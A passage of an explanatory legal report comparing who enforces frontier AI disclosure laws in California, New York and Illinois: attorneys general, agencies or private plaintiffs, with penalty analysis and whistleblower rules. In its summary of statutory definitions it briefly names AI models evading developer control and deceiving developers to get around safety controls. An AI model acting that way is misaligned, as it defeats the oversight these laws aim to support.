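# Who enforces frontier AI disclosure laws: state attorneys general or private plaintiffs

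## What the disclosure laws require and the ways a law can be enforced

A frontier AI disclosure law requires companies that build the most compute-intensive AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Three American states have passed one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect in January 2027, but the Illinois law's framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

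The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to federal securities regulation, because the state requires developers to disclose information and leaves the public and others to judge it. But investors can often sue a company that misled them, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no such right to members of the public whom an AI developer misled about catastrophic risk. Both laws leave penalties to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Whether that is wise depends on what the laws require and what different enforcers can do about a breach.

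### The duties the three states share

California, New York and Illinois deliberately copied from one another's laws. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as harmonizing directly with California's rules, and Dunne (2026), writing after Illinois acted, calls the laws "an intentionally coordinated set". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds their definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms nearly identical. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report comparing the three laws, John Bailey thinks mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives a similar rationale. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they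 act early or act too late if they wait, so the state lets developers design their own safety practices and collects evidence on whether those practices work.

All three laws reach only a few companies. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The most extensive duties apply to large frontier developers, which California and New York define as companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws also cover a narrow set of risks. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage,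 in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights (the model's trained parameters), and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments.

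A developer must then do what its framework promises. This duty is the most unusual of the four because it makes the company's own text the legal standard. An enforcer has to show that the developer broke its own commitments, so a developer that made few commitments, or vague ones, has little to breach. Illinois will add audits, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes as checks of each company against its own standards.

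Developers must also report critical safety incidents: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, that causes death or injury; and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. California gives developers 15 days to report. New York gives them 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, so an outsider who suspects that a company failed to report an incident cannot check by requesting the records.

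Finally, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. California excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

A breach of any of these duties usually injures no one a court could identify. If a company posts its framework late or skips a test it promised to run, no one immediately loses money. This matters for enforcement because private lawsuits ordinarily begin with someone's loss.

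### Who can enforce a statute, and what each can win

When drafting a law, a legislature decides who can enforce it and can choose more than one enforcer. The available remedies also vary. A civil penalty goes to the state whether or not anyone can prove a loss. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop. Restitution returns money that a defendant took from particular people, while damages compensate for a loss, which may be far larger than the defendant's gain. Statutory damages are a fixed sum per violation that a plaintiff can recover without proving a loss. Fee shifting makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

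| Enforcer | What a win can bring | Who pays for the case |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Civil penalties, injunctions, often restitution for consumers | The state budget; sometimes outside lawyers who take a share |
| Regulatory agency | Fines and orders after a hearing | The agency's budget, or a levy on the companies it oversees |
| District, city or county attorney | Civil penalties and injunctions, where a statute names the office | The county or city |
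| Private person | Damages or statutory damages, injunctions, fees where a statute shifts them | The plaintiff, or a lawyer who is paid only on success |
| Class of private people | The same remedies, multiplied by the number of members | The class's lawyers, who recover fees from the award or settlement |

Public enforcement can involve more than one office. *Cal. Civ. Code § 1748.83* bars private suits for violations of its chapter but lets the attorney general, every district attorney, and the lawyers of the largest cities and their counties sue for penalties of up to $10,000 a violation. If one office isn't interested in a case, another may take it. SB 53 has no such list of enforcers for its penalty.

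Private plaintiffs face the extra hurdle of standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury, even if Congress has granted a right to sue over the violation alone. TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 class members as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals, but only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties could recover for that error. State courts can apply looser rules, and some do.

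When a statute creates a duty but doesn't specify who may sue, courts ask whether the legislature meant to give private people a remedy. The US Supreme Court used to find such remedies more readily, and in *Cort v. Ash* (1975) it weighed four factors, including whether the plaintiff belonged to the class the statute was meant to benefit. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), it has required evidence that Congress intended to create both a private right and a private remedy, and it treats an express grant of enforcement power to an agency as a sign that Congress intended no other means of enforcement.

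State courts have moved in the same direction, though not uniformly. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casinos* (2010), California's Supreme Court looked for clear statutory language creating a private right or, failing that, legislative history showing that intent. New York's highest court asks, under *Sheehy v. Big Flats Community Day* (1989), whether a private suit would both serve the statute's purpose and fit the legislative scheme. Under *Fisher v. Lexington Health Care* (1999), Illinois courts imply a right only where the statute would be ineffective in practice without one. Private plaintiffs would struggle to meet any of these tests under a disclosure law that names the attorney general as enforcer, and Morrison Foerster reads the RAISE Act as expressly disclaiming a private right.

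### California's Unfair Competition Law

California is a special case because its Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, offers a way around this. The UCL prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and the plaintiff need not prove that the company meant to deceive. Courts have never settled on one test for an unfair practice in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, while others require a link to a policy that the legislature has already declared. An unlawful practice is one that breaks another federal, state or local law. Lawyers call this borrowing, because the plaintiff sues under the UCL for a violation of the other law.

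The borrowed statute does not have to allow private suits. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff use the UCL against a supermarket chain accused of selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute banning such sales gave private people no right to sue. A year later, *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* held that plaintiffs may not use the UCL where the legislature has permitted the conduct or barred the action itself. A statute's silence about private suits does not count as a bar. In 2026, a group of nonprofits tried to borrow SB 53 in this way against five AI developers.

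The attorney general, district attorneys and certain city and county lawyers may sue under the UCL, and only they may collect its civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can obtain injunctions and restitution but not damages, and can sometimes recover legal fees under a separate California statute for suits in the public interest. Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public, even without having been injured. One Beverly Hills firm, the Trevor Law Group, sued many auto-repair shops and restaurants over minor violations and pressed them for quick settlements, until the attorney general sued the firm under the same statute. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered injury in fact and lost money or property because of the practice.

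### Public and private enforcement in theory

The modern debate began with doubts about public enforcement. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Gary Becker and George Stigler (1974) observed that an official on a fixed salary gains little from catching a violator, while the violator would pay up to the full value of the penalty to escape it. They proposed either paying officials enough that they would not want to risk dismissal, or paying enforcers by results. In its fullest form, the second proposal would let private firms catch violators and keep the fines.

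In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975), William Landes and Richard Posner argued that private enforcement for profit would tend to produce too much enforcement. A government can deter violations while spending little by setting a high fine and catching few people. Under private enforcement, however, a higher fine attracts more enforcers, so the chance of being caught also rises. Landes and Posner also saw an advantage in the public enforcer's limited budget. Statutes often cover more conduct than their purpose requires, and an agency can ignore harmless violations, whereas a private enforcer will pursue any case that pays.

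Steven Shavell argued in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive to Use the Legal System* (1997) that there may be too many private suits or too few. A person deciding whether to sue weighs his own costs and winnings. He ignores the costs he imposes on the defendant and the courts, which can lead to too many suits, and the benefit to strangers when other companies take more care, which can lead to too few. Suppose a suit would cost the victim $3,000 and everyone else $6,000. A victim who has lost $10,000 sues, even if no company could have prevented the loss and the case changes nothing. A victim who has lost $2,000 does not sue, even if the threat of a suit would have led a hundred companies to fix the problem for a few dollars each. Disclosure breaches are an extreme form of the second case because a reader's personal loss from a missing risk assessment is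 close to zero, so nobody sues unless the law sets a fixed award or provides for lawyers' fees. A fixed award then risks the excessive enforcement that worried Landes and Posner.

*Private Enforcement* (2013), by Stephen Burbank, Sean Farhang and Herbert Kritzer, argues that private suits add resources the legislature does not have to appropriate, draw on what people close to the violation know, and continue when a new administration loses interest in the law. The drawbacks it lists are that private suits let judges without expertise make policy, produce inconsistent rulings, and can discourage regulated companies from cooperating with the regulator. The argument about inside knowledge is weaker for AI disclosure laws than in employment or antitrust cases. The people close to an AI developer's violation are mostly its own staff, and SB 53 gives staff who work on safety risks a private right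 to sue if the developer retaliates against them or gags them.

The attorney general is not neutral either. In *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public*, Margaret Lemos (2012) compared attorneys general who sue on behalf of their citizens with lawyers who bring class actions. Class members normally receive notice and, where money is at stake, a chance to opt out, and a judge must find that their representatives are adequate. Citizens represented by an attorney general usually have none of these protections, even though a settlement may extinguish their own claims and the attorney general may want headlines or money for the state more than compensation for them. Her concern applies most strongly to consumer cases. A penalty for failing to publish a document extinguishes nobody's claim, but political motives can influence the choice of target just as easily.

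### The expected penalty

These arguments meet in a short calculation, which descends from Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. A company that is considering a breach faces a chance *p* that someone sues, a chance *q* that the enforcer then wins, a sum *S* payable on losing, and defence costs *D* payable either way. Its expected cost is

*p* × (*q* × *S* + *D*).

If complying costs more than that, a company that cares only about money will not comply.

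Suppose a developer would have to spend $2 million on a risk assessment that its framework promises. In this hypothetical case, the penalty for skipping it is $1 million, defending a suit would cost $1.5 million, the attorney general has a 5 percent chance of suing, and the state wins 60 percent of such cases. The expected cost of skipping the assessment is 0.05 × ($0.6 million + $1.5 million), or $105,000, about a twentieth of the cost of doing it. For compliance to be cheaper, the chance of a suit would have to rise to about 95 percent with the same penalty, or the penalty would have to rise to about $64 million with the same chance of a suit.

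If private plaintiffs can sue for $1,000 each, a class of 200,000 members can claim $200 million. With a 40 percent chance of suit, a $3 million defence and even a 25 percent chance of losing once sued, skipping the assessment has an expected cost of $21.2 million, so the developer runs it. But courts and plaintiffs make mistakes. If a company that complied still faces a 20 percent chance of suit and then a 10 percent chance of losing, its expected cost is $4.6 million. The incentive to comply is the difference, $16.6 million, and it shrinks as mistaken suits become more common.

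The formula leaves out reputation, which may matter more than a $1 million penalty to a developer that sells to banks and governments. It also assumes that the company can estimate *p*, which is hard under a law that no one has yet enforced.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every enforcement regime in the sections that follow, and each bears on a term of the calculation.

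1. What litigation costs and risks does the regime create? This covers *S* and *D*, and above all what they amount to for a company that obeyed the law.
2. How far does politics decide who is sued? An attorney general may seek higher office, share a party with the governor, or come from a state whose economy depends on the defendant. Private lawyers have a bias of their own, toward defendants who can pay.
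3. Does the enforcer have the money and the technical skill? To show that a developer departed from its own testing protocol, someone must understand the protocol and obtain the test records.
4. How likely is any enforcement at all? Here detection comes before willingness. The advocacy group behind Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If the group is right, *p* is small however eager the enforcer, and a private right of action would raise it only for breaches that outsiders can see.

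## California's SB 53

SB 53 was the first of the three laws to take effect. It makes a large frontier developer liable for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and lists four kinds of violation. The penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". How much private enforcement California allows depends largely on how broadly that restriction applies.

### The four violations

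A developer owes a penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a document that the act requires, or if the document is not compliant. A framework that omits one of the ten topics on the statutory list is therefore a violation even if it is published on time. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house. This summary is not made public. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, so an attorney general who doubts a redaction can still ask for the original.

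SB 53 includes a defence only for false or misleading statements. The developer isn't liable if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive's sincere belief in an absurd safety claim is not enough. The act doesn't specify who has to prove the defence, although California courts usually require the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies. A company that honestly forgets to send a quarterly summary has no such defence, and its honesty can only reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

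A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to OES. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours after discovery to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. OES may accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's if the federal one is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates SB 53, so California's attorney general could enforce a federal rule.

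The remaining violation is a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. This is harder to prove when the framework has changed, because a developer has 30 days to publish a material change, and until then the document on its website may not be the one it follows. If the developer skipped a promised test during that period, the state would need internal records to establish which version applied at the time.

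SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report incidents, publish a basic transparency report and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers owe penalties. A developer with $400 million in revenue that conceals an incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. To pursue that developer, the state would have to use another statute, such as the Unfair Competition Law.

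The act also does not define what counts as one violation. It sets no daily rate, so a framework that is missing for 200 days could be one violation or many. A single lapse could also count more than once. For example, a developer might skip a risk assessment that its framework promises, publish a transparency report without the required summary, and then claim to have followed its framework. On a strict count, it would have committed three violations and could owe $3 million. With that penalty, complying is cheaper for the hypothetical developer with a $2 million assessment once the chance of a suit exceeds about 61 percent, compared with about 95 percent for a single $1 million penalty.

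A judge might treat all three as one episode. But in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the California Supreme Court counted violations of a false-advertising law by the number of people who received the false claims. That method would make SB 53's cap almost meaningless. It fits the act poorly, though, because the act penalizes the developer's failure or statement and doesn't mention who was misled.

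### What the attorney-general clause restricts

Read literally, the clause restricts only who can recover the civil penalty, and doesn't bar others from suing over a violation. The legislature used broader wording in the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets consumers sue over certain data breaches but provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no such sentence. Its closing provisions state that its duties are cumulative with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

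A developer would answer that the legislature capped the penalty, tied it to severity and let only one office seek it, and that private suits over the same breaches would upset that design. It could also argue that the closing provision preserves only the rights people had before SB 53, when nobody had a right to see a frontier AI framework. A plaintiff could reply that the UCL is existing law and has long applied to breaches of statutes passed after it. The literal reading has more support in the text, but a court could reasonably go either way, and whether a private plaintiff can base a UCL claim on a breach of SB 53 depends on which reading it adopts.

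On either reading, a person injured in an AI-assisted attack can still sue the developer for negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred and the plaintiff belongs to the group the statute protects. A breach of SB 53 might trigger this presumption. The developer would object that the legislature wrote the publication duties to inform people and that these duties don't themselves prevent injuries. That argument is stronger for a late transparency report than for a skipped safety measure. A negligence suit is possible only after someone has been harmed.

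The clause also prevents district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys, who bring many of California's consumer cases, from recovering SB 53's penalty. If the clause restricts nothing else, they can still sue over the same breach under the UCL, for up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 also overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore can't pass its own version and have its city attorney enforce it.

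The attorney general's powers under the act are also narrow. The act provides for a penalty but doesn't mention injunctions, so the attorney general would need the UCL to get a court order requiring a developer to publish a missing document.

### From SB 1047 to a $1 million cap

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a much tougher bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September hearing, SB 1047 would have required developers of the costliest models to undergo independent audits, be able to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have created a state board to oversee the rules.

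SB 1047 also relied on the attorney general, but would have given the office stronger powers. If a developer's model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that is $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions, damages and punitive damages. These penalties depended on harm or imminent danger, whereas SB 53's smaller penalty applies even if a breach endangers nobody.

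Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He criticized the bill for singling out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and for regulating before there was enough evidence. He accepted the need for penalties, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, which published its final report in June 2025.

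The recommendations the committee quotes from the report cover transparency, incident reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, but not who should bring suits. The group also presented disclosure partly as protection against lawsuits, suggesting that public standards and outside verification could let companies demonstrate good practice and so reduce their legal exposure, compared with "the uncertainties of purely reactive litigation".

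The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that early drafts of the bill dealt with a public computing cluster and the protection of employees who report risks. Wiener added the publication duties and the attorney general's penalty after the working group had reported and the Senate had passed the bill 37–0. The employees' right to sue therefore predates the transparency duties, whose violation employees can now report.

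In July 2025, Wiener agreed to graduated penalties, according to the earlier *SB 53* analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The lowest tier covered unknowing violations that endangered no one, such as a late report, and gave the developer 30 days after the attorney general's notice to fix the problem. The highest covered knowing violations that created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe. Independent auditors would have checked large developers every year from 2030 and sent summaries to the attorney general.

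In September, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed the audits and tiers, and added the defence for reasonable good-faith statements. The committee's staff called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047. Wiener told the committee that the attorney general would also lose the power to issue regulations, according to a CalMatters transcript of the hearing. The Senate approved the amended bill 29–8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it that month.

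| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Size threshold, besides computing power | $100 million to train the model | $100 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
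| Developers report incidents to | Attorney general | Attorney general | OES |

The lower penalty cap matters less if suits are rare. If the developer that would save $2 million by skipping an assessment faces a 5 percent chance of suit, its expected cost is $375,000 with a $10 million penalty and $105,000 with a $1 million penalty, so it saves money by skipping the assessment in both cases. The amendments that reduced the information the attorney general receives probably did more damage, because they lower the chance of any suit. Audit summaries would have given the office an outsider's account of each company's compliance every year. The July draft sent incident reports directly to the attorney general, but they now go to OES, which may pass them to other state agencies but has no duty to do so. As a result, the attorney general may never see a misleading incident report, even though no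 other office can penalize the developer for it.

The amendments also narrowed what developers must report. The July draft would have required them to report any theft of model weights and the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The enacted law requires them to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Companies also lost the 30-day grace period when the tiers were removed. A developer that files a report a week late now depends on the attorney general's restraint and on how severe a judge considers the violation.

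### The arguments over penalties

Neither supporters nor opponents mention private suits in the letters quoted in the legislature's analyses. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless amended. They jointly objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued in a letter quoted in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) that whistleblowers or regulators could interpret the vague definition of catastrophic risk subjectively. It did not make the same complaint about plaintiffs' lawyers, whom business lobbyists usually target when they object to vague statutes.

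Supporters asked for little more than the bill offered. Anthropic said one of the bill's benefits was that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, stressed that the burden was small compared with what companies already did voluntarily. The industry had helped defeat SB 1047 and would surely have fought a private right of action, and the sponsors had a bill that one leading developer was willing to endorse.

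The legislative debate's silence on private suits hurts plaintiffs who sue under SB 53 itself but helps those who sue under the UCL. Under *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casinos*, a plaintiff who claims that SB 53 implies a private right to sue needs clear wording or legislative history in support, and the debate supplies none. A UCL plaintiff needs only the absence of a bar, and because opponents never asked the legislature to forbid private suits, they left no record of a decision to do so.

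### The attorney general's budget

California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, estimated that SB 53 would cost it $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff in its consumer protection section, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. SB 53 doesn't appropriate any money, and according to the Senate analysis, the department could implement the bill only if the legislature provided more funding.

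The estimate is also somewhat out of date. The same figures appear in the California Legislature's floor analysis of the September 2 version, which would still have had the department set up the reporting system and review incident reports. OES now does that work, so a smaller team might be enough. On the original figures, the state would have to win two maximum penalties a year to cover the unit's cost. Eight people could check whether a handful of developers had published their documents. A contested case over whether a company's biological-weapons tests matched its own protocol would be much harder, because it would need scientists as well as lawyers, and the developer could spend far more on both.

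### The suit that employees can bring

SB 53 lets one group of private plaintiffs sue, the "covered employees" responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its Labor Code provisions protect them at every frontier developer, not only the large ones. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate, and may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports.

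The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A reasonable but mistaken belief is enough, so a tester fired for reporting a skipped evaluation can win even if the evaluation turns out to have been optional.

The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the developer's action against her. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. She can ask for an injunction at the start of the case, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues as well as the harm to her. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court may order the developer to pay her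 legal fees, but the section doesn't provide the same for a winning developer.

SB 53 sets no statutory damages for retaliation, but its remedies add to those in other California laws, including section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. That section, the state's general whistleblower statute, also protects employees whom SB 53 does not cover.

The September amendments removed contractors from the right's coverage. The committee's staff noted that this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers, who probe a model for dangerous behaviour, without protection. Disclosures to journalists aren't protected either. The Senate analysis also warned that the bill didn't clearly specify which public body would enforce these rules.

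Most importantly, the employee sues over what the company did to her. A developer that breaks its framework but leaves the whistleblower in her job faces no such suit, and a court order reinstating a fired whistleblower doesn't by itself require the company to run the missing test. Her case can still help the attorney general, because a trial over her dismissal is likely to bring out evidence of what she reported. She can also report directly to the attorney general instead of going through OES.

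### What outsiders could plead

Private plaintiffs who get past the attorney-general clause still have to allege facts, and SB 53 keeps many of the facts they would need secret. To claim that a developer concealed an incident, a plaintiff needs to know that the event occurred, that it met the statutory definition, that the developer discovered it more than 15 days ago and that OES received no report. The public-records exemption prevents outsiders from checking the last of these. From January 2027, OES will publish a yearly summary, but its information will be anonymized and aggregated. A reader might learn that developers reported three incidents, but not which developers reported them or whether another company failed to report one.

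The same exemption covers the summaries of in-house risk assessments and reports from employees. In *Khoury v. Maly's of California* (1993), a California appeals court required UCL plaintiffs to state the facts of a violation with reasonable particularity. A plaintiff who only suspects that a secret report is missing will struggle to meet that test. The attorney general can subpoena records before filing a case, while private plaintiffs generally have to sue before they can obtain documents.

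Other breaches are easier to see. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework or a transparency report on its website, and can compare the tests promised in the framework with those summarized in the report. False statements fall in between, because showing that a company misdescribed its testing usually takes a leak, a news report or a former employee. A private right of action would therefore add most to the enforcement of publicly visible breaches, which the attorney general needs the least help finding.

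The legislature kept the reports confidential because it found that they could contain information that might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Industry groups wanted stronger safeguards. Developers may also report more candidly if their reports can't be used as evidence in a class action. But the legislature could have protected technical details and still disclosed which companies had filed a report. Such a list would let outsiders notice when a company hadn't reported a public accident, though it might also draw suits against the companies that reported honestly.

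### The companion-chatbot law

The same legislature did create a private right of action in another AI bill that year. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a social relationship with their users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it with SB 53 among its 2025 bills, and Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53. Operators must make clear that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must maintain and publish a protocol for handling talk of suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't a person and that they should take a break.

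Under SB 243, a person who suffers injury in fact from a violation can sue for an injunction, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and legal fees. If a thousand users each prove one violation, they recover at least $1 million, which is the most SB 53 allows for a single violation. Unlike that cap, total damages under SB 243 increase with the number of people harmed.

The difference between the acts is defensible. A teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt himself is an identifiable victim with a strong reason to sue, and his chat history gives him and his family much of the evidence. No one is in that position when a developer fails to publish a risk assessment. SB 243's own publication requirement has the same problem, since an operator that never posts its suicide protocol may not have injured anyone who can sue. But SB 243 shows that the legislature considered private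 suits against AI companies acceptable in principle and knew how to write them into a statute.

### The cap and the developers' revenue

According to a CalMatters hearing transcript, Wiener told legislators that he did not want the bill to "sweep up startups". The bill's revenue threshold was then $100 million. The enacted threshold of $500 million leaves only companies for which $1 million is a small sum, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 17.5 hours.

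A developer's revenue can be many times the threshold. The table compares a company at the threshold with two hypothetical developers that earn $10 billion and $50 billion a year.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Maximum penalties needed to reach 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the threshold) | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 5 |
| $10 billion (hypothetical) | 0.01% | 53 minutes | 100 |
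| $50 billion (hypothetical) | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes | 500 |

A cap of 0.2 percent of revenue would burden every large developer as heavily as $1 million burdens the smallest, and would come to $100 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The industry's complaint about paperwork errors has some merit for companies near the threshold, for which the maximum fine for a late form would be harsh. For the largest developers, the fine is negligible, and the real deterrent is a court's public finding that the company broke its own safety commitments. The attorney general may not obtain that finding, because companies commonly settle such cases without admitting wrongdoing.

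## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois copied most of California's disclosure duties but leave less room for private lawsuits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that both states' laws expressly rule out a private right of action, while California's SB 53 has no comparable clause. Both states also tried to give their enforcers more help than California gave its attorney general. New York set up a specialist office funded by developers, and Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year.

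### How New York cut its penalties

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will promptly revise it. The revision, S8828, became chapter 96 of the state's 2026 laws on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It rewrote much of the act to follow California's approach and set the start date at January 1, 2027. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026) reproduces the superseded text, including the penalties that Hochul first signed.

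| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Court orders the act provides for | Injunctions and declarations | None listed |
| Test for the largest developers | Computing used in training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
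| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The hypothetical developer described earlier would save $2 million by skipping a promised assessment. Under the June bill, skipping it would have become unprofitable once the chance of a suit passed about 27 percent, or 10 percent for a repeat offence. Under the amended act, those thresholds are about 95 and 61 percent.

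The higher cap for repeat offences may also be hard to reach, because the penalty section doesn't define a "subsequent" violation. If a lawsuit covers three violations and the second and third count as subsequent, the developer can owe up to $7 million, compared with $3 million in California. If the higher cap applies only after an earlier judgment, the limit for that lawsuit is $3 million. A company that settles its first case without admitting a violation might then never face the higher cap.

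The amendment also made the attorney general's job easier in one respect. The June bill forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the attorney general might have needed a great deal of scientific evidence to persuade a judge that a particular model was too dangerous to release. The final act requires only that developers publish, report and do what they promised, and a small legal team can more plausibly prove a violation of those duties.

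### Who can enforce the RAISE Act

The attorney general is not the RAISE Act's only enforcer, and the act does not authorize the Department of Financial Services (DFS) to fine developers for unsafe conduct.

Section 1427 of the General Business Law, published as the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), provides that the attorney general "may bring a civil action to recover a civil penalty". The section doesn't use the words "only" or "exclusive", but this changes little in practice. It names no district attorney, city lawyer or agency, and a public office generally can't collect a penalty unless a statute empowers it to. The attorney general is therefore the sole enforcer of the penalty for the four violations that New York shares with California.

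DFS can also fine developers, but only over registration. Section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its identity, owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus any assessment it owes. At that rate, the daily fines would take almost three years to reach $1 million. The office cannot use this power to punish a developer for hiding an incident or breaking its own framework.

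The two powers may overlap. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the attorney general can penalize a missing disclosure statement. That reading fits the text, which covers any document a developer must "publish or transmit", and section 1428 says its fines are in addition to other penalties. Because of a drafting error, the daily fine applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term missing from the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). A judge would probably read it as a large developer's frontier model, but a company could cite the error when contesting a fine.

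The RAISE Act itself gives private plaintiffs no right to sue. Section 1427 bars courts from reading the article to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action" for any violation. The text Hochul first signed had only the word "establish", so the amendment widened the bar slightly. The bar almost rules out an implied right under *Sheehy*.

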